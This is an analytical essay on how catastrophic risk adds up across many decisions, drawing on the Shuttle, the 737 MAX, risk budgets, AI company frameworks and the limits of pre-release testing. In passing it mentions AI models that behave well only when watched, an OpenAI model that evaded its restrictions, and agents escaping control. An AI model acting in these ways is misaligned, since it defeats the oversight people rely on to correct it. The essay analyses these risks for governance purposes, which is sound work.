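If Compton's limit of three in a million was the chance that the theorists had misunderstood how nitrogen burns, a thousand identical explosions would carry a total risk of at most three in a million, because the theorists would be right about all of them or wrong about all of them. The total would reach 0.3% only if each explosion had a separate chance of igniting the air. Bethe's objection to giving ignition a probability makes sense for the physics, but not for the theorists' confidence in it.

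If all the trials share the same doubt about whether a process is dangerous, their total risk can't exceed the chance that it is, but the total may be far below that limit and still growing. Suppose the process has the same 1% chance of being dangerous but, if it is, causes a disaster in only one trial in a million. Ten trials then carry a total risk of one in ten million, and twenty carry twice as much. The collider reviewers still had to count collisions for this reason. Even if dangerous strangelets were possible, a collision might produce one very rarely, so a longer run would create more chances for one to appear.

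Some doubts about AI apply to many models at once. Developers train successive models by similar methods, so if those methods tend to produce models that behave well only when watched, many models could have the same fault. Other doubts are specific to each new model. For instance, OpenAI could not have learned from earlier versions of GPT-4o how the changes in the April 2025 update would combine.

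The total risk of many trials can depend heavily on whether they share the same unknown fact. In an example with 100 trials, each has a 0.5% risk of disaster, from a 1% chance that a danger is real and a 50% chance that the trial causes disaster if it is. If all 100 trials depend on the same unknown fact, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1%. If a company builds ten models, each with its own unknown fact, and runs ten trials of each, the chance is about 9.6%. If every trial has its own unknown fact, it is 39%. Estimating the total therefore requires judging how similar the models are, as well as knowing the risk of each trial, and researchers have no established way to measure this kind of similarity.

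When a harm can happen more than once, a shared fault makes it less likely to happen at all but worse when it does. Ten trials with a 0.5% risk each produce an average of 0.05 disasters, whether the faults are separate or shared. Separate faults give a 4.9% chance of at least one disaster, usually just one, while a shared fault gives a 1% chance of about five. A business that runs thousands of copies of one model has a similar problem, because an undiscovered fault in one copy is probably in all of them.

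### When the risk rises or falls

Even if the uncertainties about each decision are independent, the risk may differ from one decision to the next. Suppose the first decision carries a 1% risk, and engineers learn enough from each decision to halve the risk of the next. The risks add up to 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which stays below 2% however many decisions they make.

Now suppose the risk starts at only 0.1% but doubles with each decision. The first six decisions carry risks of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6% and 3.2%, for a total of about 6%, compared with 0.6% if the risk had stayed at 0.1%. If the doubling continues for four more decisions, the total reaches 72%. Each decision carries more risk than all the earlier ones combined, so a long safe record is little evidence that the next decision will be safe. Averaging the past risks would also greatly understate the risk of the next decision.

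Even if the risk per decision keeps falling, the cumulative risk can become very large if the decline is too slow. If the risk is 1% for the first decision, half of that for the second, a third of it for the third and so on, the cumulative risk is just over 5% after 100 decisions. It keeps growing extremely slowly after that, and approaches certainty if the decisions never end.

Rockets are a real example of a risk that falls with experience. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the 1986 Challenger accident, Richard Feynman cites a safety officer's survey of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. That figure included the first few flights of new designs, when engineers were still finding mistakes. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps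 slightly better than 1 in 100 with special care.

The Space Shuttle's main engines improved in a similar way. They had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. Each engine had to run for about 500 seconds per mission, so the failure rate per engine per mission fell from roughly 1 in 19 in the first half to 1 in 83 in the second. Feynman guessed that at least one new kind of failure would appear in the next 250,000 seconds, which works out at 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He added that known but unsolved faults would increase the risk.

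AI developers also find and fix faults, as OpenAI did after its long-running model evaded its restrictions. But the engineers were mostly improving one engine, whereas an AI company keeps replacing its model with a more capable one and giving it longer tasks and more access to other systems. Repairs reduce the hazard, but new abilities may increase it, and the past record does not show which effect will be stronger in the next model.

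### What the Shuttle's safe flights showed

Feynman found that before the loss of Challenger, NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA eventually flew the Shuttle 135 times. It lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. The formula shows how differently the two estimates would have prepared people for this:

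| Estimated risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.14% | Less than one in a million |

Two losses are too few to establish the true risk, which also changed as NASA modified the vehicle. But they fit the engineers' estimate well and make the managers' estimate almost impossible to believe.

Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 79% chance of completing those 24 flights without a loss. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers claimed, the chance was almost 100%. The safe record therefore favoured the managers' figure only slightly, and was also consistent with a risk a thousand times greater. Feynman compared relying on such a record to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

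Safe trials are good evidence of safety only if a dangerous system would probably have failed during them. In the earlier example, a process had a 1% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous process would cause a disaster in half of its trials. Ten safe trials would reduce the chance that the process was dangerous to about 1 in 100,000. If a dangerous process caused a disaster only once in a thousand trials, ten safe trials would reduce that chance only from 1% to 0.99%.

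Many of the Shuttle's safe flights had shown signs of trouble. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, which the designers had not expected. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that nobody understood the erosion well enough to rule out deeper erosion next time. He argued that a bridge's design has failed if a beam cracks under normal load, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through.

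He found that reviewers had gradually become less strict because earlier flights had succeeded. The original rule for some engine parts required two samples to run without failure for twice as long as the part would be used. NASA later accepted turbine blades for use up to 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had found cracks. NASA also planned to use higher engine power on future flights, and engineers expected cracks to form in about half the time at that level, so experience at the old power level was only partly relevant.

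If ten AI models cause no disaster, their developer has some evidence that its training methods are safe for models of that kind. It has much less evidence about a model that can do things none of the ten could, because a fault that depends on those abilities could not have appeared in the ten. How well the developer can estimate that risk by testing the new model is a separate question.

A clean record is less reassuring for risks that could kill everyone, because people can look back only on a history in which humanity survived, however high the danger was. Philosophers call this the *anthropic shadow*. AI Impacts therefore doubts the collider reviewers' argument that empty space has survived countless cosmic-ray collisions. The survival of neutron stars, which the LHC reviewers used as evidence against dangerous black holes, does not have this weakness, because people on Earth could live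 to see that a distant neutron star had disappeared.

### State risk and transition risk

The risks discussed so far come from separate decisions, but some risks grow as time passes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with distinguishing state risks from transition risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *transition risk*, also called a step risk, comes from changing to a new condition. People face it once, during the change, and a slower change is not necessarily more dangerous.

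The same formula applies to state risk, with years in place of decisions. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 9.5% over a century, the same as 100 decisions at 0.1% each. People in a dangerous state therefore have a reason to leave it quickly. For a transition risk, speed might help or hurt, depending on whether longer preparation can make the change safer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to having surgery for severe heart disease. An untreated patient is unlikely to die on any one day, but the risk adds up over months. Surgery has a much higher immediate risk, but the patient faces it only once. A patient who waits might benefit from a better technique, but might die first.

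Suppose the world faces a background risk of 1% a year, and a transition would currently carry a risk of 10%. Going ahead at once gives a 90% chance of survival. If a year of preparation reduces the transition risk to 8%, waiting raises the overall chance to 0.99 × 0.92, or about 91.1%. If a second year reduces the transition risk only to 7.5%, the overall chance falls to about 90.7%, because the extra year of background risk outweighs the extra safety. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder with the same logic, in which the best time to go ahead is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk.

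The answer depends heavily on which deaths count as background risk. Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people alive today, so it includes their deaths from ageing and disease. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if all goes well. Launching it immediately increases their expected remaining life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40. If success gave them only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

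These figures don't include the loss of future generations, which the paper deliberately leaves aside. For someone worried mainly about human extinction, the relevant background risk is the much smaller chance that humanity dies out while it waits. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's earlier book, reports that he considered the state risks of the world before advanced AI low relative to the step risk from AI. This was a major reason he thought rapid progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

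The EA Forum describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, which comes from passing through a transition. A transition can also create a state risk, which lasts as long as the new conditions do. Scientists invented nuclear weapons only once, but the danger of nuclear war has lasted as long as governments have kept the weapons. Similarly, a company can release a model in a day and leave it in use for years. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive through many gradual advances and deployments instead of one launch, although he expects his reasoning to carry over. Each of these smaller transitions could then change the level of risk that people live with until the next.

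### A known fault in a growing fleet

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond. On 3 December the FAA finished analyzing what could happen if the directive stayed in force but Boeing never fixed the software.

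The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* gives an estimate of more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths across an estimated fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, or about one crash every two years. With 15 crashes expected, at least one was practically certain, although the danger on any particular flight was tiny.

The analysis described a state risk, which grew with every month of flying and every aircraft that Boeing delivered. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so it did not expect the situation to last for 30 years and allowed the aircraft to keep flying. In the five months between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more, bringing the fleet to 387.

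The FAA's figures imply a fairly low risk of a crash in the 97 days between the analysis and the second crash, on 10 March 2019. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for all 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. A fleet of 387 would then have about a 4% chance of a crash in a year and about a 1% chance in 97 days. The 97-day chance would be about 2% if the average aircraft flew for only half of the 30 years.

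Unlikely events do happen, but there was also reason to think the estimate was too low. It assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react properly if MCAS activated by mistake. FAA guidance allowed pilots four seconds to recognise and respond to this kind of fault, but in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA.

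FAA administrator Steve Dickson defended the decision to keep the aircraft flying. Aerospace America reports that the agency had relied on its emergency directive, and Dickson told Congress that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash. In later written answers, however, he said the agency had known about the sensor and MCAS and had already decided that the system needed a design change.

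In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off" in a briefing to two members of Congress. The other 737 MAX aircraft had the same software, so the crash was evidence about all of them, which an accident caused by separate bad luck would not have been. In the example of ten trials with a shared unknown, a disaster on the first trial would prove that the process was dangerous and raise the probability of disaster on the next trial to 50%. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash, by which time 346 people had died.

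## What limit on each decision keeps the total tolerable?

A passenger on a 737 MAX faced a tiny risk on any one flight, yet the FAA forecast more than 15 crashes for the fleet. These describe the same danger, measured per flight and across the whole fleet. A limit on AI risk also has to state what it applies to. "No more than 1 in 1,000" could apply to a training run, a model, a developer, a year or the whole industry, and it means something different in each case.

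Suppose five developers each build two major models a year and make two major decisions about each one: whether to train it and whether to release it. Together they make 200 decisions in ten years. The table shows the total risk of catastrophe if every unit reaches its limit of 1 in 1,000 and the risks are independent.

| The limit applies to | Units in ten years | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
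| Each decision | 200 | 18% |
| Each model | 100 | 9.5% |
| Each developer in each year | 50 | 4.9% |
| The whole industry in each year | 10 | 1.0% |
| The whole industry over ten years | 1 | 0.1% |

A company and a regulator could both endorse a limit of 1 in 1,000 and still differ about the total by a factor of 180.

### How other industries choose a unit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the limits that regulators use in other fields. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years could have about a 1 in 11,000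 chance of such a failure over its life. A fleet of a thousand such airliners would have about a 9% chance of at least one such failure.

The nuclear industry sets its limits per reactor-year. In Britain, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Neither of these limits caps the industry's total risk. If airlines fly more hours or utilities build more reactors, the expected number of accidents rises even if everyone obeys the rules. That may be tolerable because most of the harm is local. A passenger's risk depends on the flights she takes, and a new reactor on another continent barely raises the risk for someone living beside an old one. A worldwide AI catastrophe would be different because everyone is exposed to every developer's decisions. If the number of decisions grows while the limit on each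 stays the same, each person's risk rises.

The period that a limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches their yearly business cycle. But they point out that terrorists might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a limit on harm within 12 months would not cover the resulting harm.

A limit also has to specify which kinds of harm it covers. US regulators used to set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch, each 30 in a million. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the old sum of 90. If an AI developer sets separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, someone has to decide whether their sum is acceptable.

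AI companies often leave this step out. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that companies tend to judge each kind of risk separately, and that criteria for accepting the combined risk are often absent or implicit. This finding concerns adding up different kinds of harm from one system. To know its total risk, a developer also needs to add up risk over many decisions and years.

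### Dividing a cap among decisions

A *risk budget* is a cap on cumulative risk, divided among the decisions that contribute to that risk. Suppose the cap is a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years, and five developers each make four major decisions a year. Dividing the 1% equally among those 200 decisions allows each a 0.005% chance of catastrophe, or 1 in 20,000.

If the developers later make three times as many decisions under the same limit, the total risk rises to about 3%, even if no model becomes more dangerous. Keeping the total at 1% would require a stricter limit of 1 in 60,000 per decision.

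The shares can differ. A regulator might reserve half the budget for the 20 most dangerous decisions, allowing each a risk of 1 in 4,000, and limit each of the other 180 to 1 in 36,000. The total would still be 1%.

Simple division is also cautious, because adding up risks can overstate the total when decisions share the same unknown. In the extreme case, all 200 decisions depend on one fact that has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the first decision causes a catastrophe. Each decision alone then carries a 1% risk, and so do all 200 together. The limit per decision that keeps the total at 1% could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100, depending on how much uncertainty the decisions share. Because that is hard to judge, the stricter limit is safer, and a developer who wants a looser one should have to show that its decisions share their uncertainty.

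### Three kinds of limit and how to get around them

The simplest rule is a fixed *per-decision threshold*, the highest probability of catastrophe that a developer may accept for one decision. Developers can apply it without knowing what their rivals are doing, but they can get around it by splitting a decision. Suppose the limit is 1 in 20,000 and a planned release carries a 1 in 10,000 risk. The developer could release the model without internet access in March and add the access in June. If each step carries half the risk, both pass, and the public still faces the risk that the rule was meant to prevent.

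Developers could also avoid a review by calling a new model an update. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, covers new frontier models, significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model already judged to be below its High level, the new version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. This avoids wasting effort on trivial changes, but a series of small updates could add up to a significant change. Comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version, instead of the version just before it, would help close this gap.

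Even an honest developer has to decide what counts as one decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. If each stage had its own allowance of 1 in 20,000, a single model could use three allowances.

An annual cap on risk removes the advantage of splitting a decision, because the risks of the parts still add up to the same total. In the example, a cap of 0.1% a year for the whole industry would keep the ten-year total to about 1%, however many decisions the developers made. If they made three times as many decisions, each would be allowed a third as much risk.

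An annual cap that counts only harm within the year would miss almost all the risk of releasing an open-weight model that criminals might misuse five years later. To prevent this, the developer would have to count the release's entire future risk in the year it publishes the weights, since it cannot withdraw them afterwards. A cap on each developer also gives companies a reason to set up subsidiaries, each with its own allowance. And because the allowance renews every year, even perfect compliance with a 0.1% cap permits a total risk of 9.5% over a century.

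A lifetime budget is a fixed amount of risk that doesn't renew. Each decision uses up part of it, and when it is gone, no further risk is permitted. If the five developers together made 60 decisions a year, each with a risk of 1 in 20,000, they would exhaust a 1% budget in three years and four months. They would then have a strong motive to redefine the budget's scope, perhaps by arguing that a new generation of AI deserves a new budget.

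If people restore a risk budget of 1% after every decade without harm, they accept a total risk of nearly 10% over a century. A danger that has passed can no longer hurt anyone, but the risk they took still counts toward that total. Safe experience can, however, justify lower risk estimates for future decisions that share the same unknown.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

All of these rules use *risk thresholds*, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead. These are levels of model ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards.

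OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Reaching this level triggers stronger safeguards, but it does not establish how likely a catastrophe is with those safeguards in place, or how many such models the world could tolerate. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and leaves the company to judge what is sufficient.

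Koessler and colleagues see good reasons to use both kinds of threshold. Risk thresholds directly address the harm people care about. They can also use the same units for different dangers, which helps a company avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting another. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But testers can measure a model's abilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate the resulting risk.

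They therefore recommend that a company set a limit on risk, map the ways a model could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold for everyday decisions. They think that, for now, the risk estimate should inform these decisions but not determine them.

Campos and colleagues propose a similar method, but start with a tolerance stated as probability and severity per unit of time. The company then sets measurable levels of ability and matching levels of protection. Experts might judge, for instance, which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. For a given tolerance, a more capable model needs stronger protection, and if the company can't provide it, it has to stop development until it can.

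Their example limit is a 10% chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. At that level, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be about 65%. They define tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, so the 10% presumably covers all models together. If five developers each claimed their own 10%, the chance of at least one event would be 41% in a single year.

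A capability threshold derived in this way also depends on the number of decisions. A company may have calculated that a certain level of ability carries a risk of 1 in 20,000. If the limit then tightens to 1 in 60,000 because the industry makes more decisions, the company needs a lower threshold or better safeguards, even if its own model has not changed.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

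The limits so far have applied to the whole risk of a decision, but developers often prefer to consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. This makes sense for dangers that were common before AI, such as cybercrime. Koessler and colleagues think a limit should usually apply to the increase in such cases, and to the total where AI creates a new danger, such as a system escaping human control. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

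Whether a model stays within the limit depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose each new model raises the yearly chance of some kind of attack by 0.1 percentage points, and the rules allow an increase of up to 0.2 points. If developers compare each model with the world just before its release, every model passes, and after 20 models the yearly chance has risen by 2 points. If they compare each model with the world in 2023, the first two pass and the third fails.

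The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this gradual increase "risk creep". Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares fixed and marginal baselines. A fixed baseline gives a clear and consistent standard, but companies that keep to it may fall behind less careful rivals, and the threats it was based on may change for reasons unrelated to AI. A marginal baseline adapts to these changes but allows small increases in risk to accumulate. A fixed baseline would burden the Forum's own members, so the Forum's warning about risk creep is more credible than its warning about lost competitiveness.

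The members had chosen different baselines by June 2025:

| Developer | What its policy took into account |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help beyond publicly available research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline for the first assessment, with room to reconsider safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones |
| Google | Whether others in the field adopted similar measures, and whether widely available models had similar abilities |
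| Meta | Whether a model made possible outcomes that existing tools, including rival models, did not |
| Microsoft | Help beyond available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI | Whether a rival had released a similarly capable system without comparable protections |

In an April 2025 announcement, OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement.

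The full policy is more restrictive than the quotation suggests. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system. It may then change its safeguards only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its protections stronger than the rival's.

These conditions would stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but whichever company is least careful could still lower the standard for everyone else. If one company drops a safeguard, others can relax theirs and still be slightly stricter, and each change might look too small to matter. OpenAI also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether its ordinary safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's behaviour can affect that decision even if OpenAI never uses the special rule.

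The rule may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August Constantin (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it after the Hugging Face breach.

Ziosi and colleagues call the accumulation of small increases in risk a "boiling frog" problem. They found that developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a rival's model. Two companies could therefore report very different marginal risks for equally dangerous models.

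A serious counterargument is that refusing to release a model may prevent little harm if criminals can already download an equally useful one. Refusing would also deny the model to honest users, including people trying to defend their computers. A developer considering one release therefore has good reason to ask what difference that release would make.

Marginal risks do not necessarily add up to the total risk. Suppose five companies each release an equally useful model, and criminals need only one. Removing any one model would change nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero, even though together they make the crimes possible. A regulator who added up the companies' assessments would wrongly conclude that there was no risk.

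The argument is also weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. A criminal with one good model may have no use for a second, but if five companies each run an AI agent that might escape their control, the fifth agent adds danger whatever the other four do. Even for misuse, a rival's model may be a poor substitute if the rival monitors users closely or can withdraw the model.

Koessler and colleagues also ask whether developers should take into account models they expect rivals to release. If they do, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Marginal risk can help a company decide whether withholding one model would do any good, but people need to know the total risk to decide whether the industry as a whole is creating too much.

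### How large should the total be?

The worked example uses a 1% cap to make the arithmetic easy. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent, who had questioned the cosmic-ray evidence about strangelets, considered what limit would be defensible. He argued that physicists had found some upper limits on the risk reassuring because the probabilities looked small, without considering how many people would die in a catastrophe.

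Kent multiplied the probability by the number of deaths. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had put the chance of a collider catastrophe below 2 in 100 million. With six billion people alive, that limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the review by Jaffe and colleagues allowed up to 60,000. These were upper limits based on astronomical evidence, and Kent did not claim that the true risk was close to them. He argued that such limits could not by themselves justify running the machine.

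He then compared the risk with official policy on radiation. To be consistent with that policy, the risk of catastrophe would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ (one in a million billion) a year, even ignoring future generations. Including them and giving extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes could justify a limit many orders of magnitude lower.

By Kent's measure, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, and a single decision at the 1 in 20,000 limit equals 400,000. Few people would accept that many expected deaths from any other industry.

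Other industries do not provide one obvious limit to copy, though. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, a difference of a factor of 100,000.

One objection to Kent's approach is that benefits should count too. People accept some risk from medicine and electricity because they would be worse off without them. A collider mainly offers scientific knowledge, and delaying it kills few people, if any, but some people expect advanced AI to prevent an enormous number of deaths. Bostrom's simplest calculation, which counts only people alive today, could justify accepting a risk of up to 97%. The gap between that figure and Kent's comes mostly from different assumptions about the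 benefits and whose lives count, so better estimates of the danger alone would not close it.

Koessler and colleagues agree that greater benefits can justify a looser limit, but explain that benefits are hard to measure. Maritime regulators looked to aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death, and measured benefit by company revenue. That would work poorly for AI because revenue may not capture the value of a scientific discovery. Developers who stand to profit would also have a reason to exaggerate the benefits.

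A budget could account for the risks of delay by recording both the risk a decision adds and the risk it removes. Suppose a model carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe but would help engineers fix software flaws that carry a risk of 2 in 10,000. Withholding the model would make a catastrophe more likely. The budget should still list the two risks separately, so that a doubtful claim about future benefits doesn't obscure a well-supported estimate of harm.

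Developers may also treat a limit as an amount of risk they are entitled to impose. Many industries therefore combine an absolute limit with a duty to reduce the remaining risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. In the worked example, a developer that could cheaply reduce a risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 would have to do so, even though it had already met the limit.

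### Who could estimate the risks and divide the budget?

A safe record alone could not show that the risk per decision was below a limit of 1 in 20,000. Being 95% confident of that would require about 60,000 similar decisions without a catastrophe, and the five developers in the example make only 200 in ten years. They would have to estimate the risk from evidence about each step towards disaster, as the collider reviewers did.

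For AI, that evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues note that there are few past incidents to learn from and that experts do not fully understand why AI systems fail. Companies know most about what their models can do, while governments may know more about terrorists' plans and weaknesses in national defences. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates when a high one would delay a release. One remedy would be to have different assessors estimate different steps, such as obtaining, producing and releasing a biological agent, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

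Rough estimates can be useful, though mostly for rejecting dangerous plans. If experts put the risk of a decision anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, they cannot tell whether it meets a limit of 1 in 20,000. If the most optimistic credible estimate is 1 in 100, the decision clearly fails, and 200 such decisions would carry a total risk of 87%. Refusing to give a number does not avoid the problem because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies already make implicit judgments about acceptable risk whenever they decide to train or release a model.

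Dividing the budget is a political problem as well as a technical one. Equal shares of a 1% cap would give each of the five developers 0.2% over ten years. If a sixth developer also took 0.2%, the total would rise to 1.2%, so the others would have to give up part of their shares to stay within the cap. They might argue that the newcomer should get less, or that the most careful company should get more. Any developer that ignored the system could use up the whole 1% with one reckless decision.

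Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aviation. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). They found general agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking. They acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Agreement about who should take part also does not give anyone the power to impose a risk budget on companies in several countries.

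A developer acting alone can still adopt a budget for its own decisions. The budget would force the developer to count updates and internal uses that it might otherwise ignore, but could not guarantee that the industry's total stayed below 1%.

### Proposals for buffers and continuous budgets

Some researchers have tried to design rules that would respond to the total risk. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Banks must hold more capital if their assets are riskier, and regulators can raise the requirement for all banks when risk is building up across the financial system. Mehta proposes similar safety buffers, made up of restrictions and tests instead of money, for AI systems that companies use internally.

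His main measure of how much damage a system could do is:

exposure score = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the system misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and those with full access to the model. A third measures how consistently the system behaves safely under pressure. A system with a high exposure score or inconsistent behaviour would need tighter isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or more independent audits. The requirements would become stricter for everyone when AI abilities were advancing quickly across the leading companies.

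This avoids estimating the probability of catastrophe, but for the same reason it cannot show that the total risk is below 1% or any other cap. The scores for autonomy and reach are also measured against a moving baseline, so if every company doubled its systems' autonomy, their autonomy scores would stay the same. The measure of training compute and the rule about rapid advances might catch some of this growth, but a long series of slow increases could still go undetected. Mehta offers the scheme as a voluntary pilot, and nobody has tested it. He describes some of its weights as placeholders and acknowledges that neither of the US agencies he has in mind has the authority to demand reports of AI incidents or enforce the rules.

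Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a risk budget that a monitor would check continuously while an AI system is in use. They divide the risk among the system's data, hardware and model, and give each part its own limit. The monitor would compare the system's actual behaviour with its predicted behaviour, estimate which part caused any discrepancy, and then restrict or change that part. They aim to keep all three parts within their limits with a chosen probability over a set period.

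The method's mathematical guarantees depend on well-calibrated estimates and on the monitor having effective ways to intervene. The paper acknowledges that the true risks are not directly observable. The method has not been tested on a working AI system, and its three-part division leaves out human oversight, outside tools and interactions among several AI systems, though the paper says others could add these.

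Their budget also differs from the 1% cap in the worked example because it limits the risk at each moment, so a system could stay within its limits every day while its cumulative risk grew. To cap the total, the monitor would have to keep a running sum of the risk and tighten the limits as the budget ran out. It would also have to share that sum with the monitors of every other developer's systems, since five separate budgets of 1% would allow a total of almost 5%.

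## What can tests before release show about later harm?

Using a risk budget requires an estimate of the risk of each decision, and for a new model much of that estimate comes from tests before release. Tests are most informative when they randomly sample real use, because the model then gets the same kinds of requests and the same tools as it will after release, and testers can expect it to behave the same way. Actual tests fall short of this ideal, and even ideal tests would leave a lot unknown.

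### What a clean record allows

If a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p equals 3/n, that chance is about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which works well when n is above 30.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule when some were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has lost none of her first 100 patients could still have a death rate of up to 3%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that did not appear in trials.

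An AI model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that would mean up to 300,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, testers would need to run three billion tests without a failure, which is equal to three days of real use.

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as pessimistic and warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose ten models each pass 10,000 tests. Adding their limits gives a combined failure rate of 30 in 10,000. But if their combined rate were 3 in 10,000, all ten would have only a 5% chance of passing, so that is the correct limit for the total. A regulator who added the ten limits to see how much of a risk budget the models had used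 would get a figure ten times too high.

### Why testing cannot prove software extremely reliable

Aircraft engineers met this problem long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that a computer system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about the software and watches it run without failing for some time. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

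chance of no failure = time tested ÷ (time tested + t)

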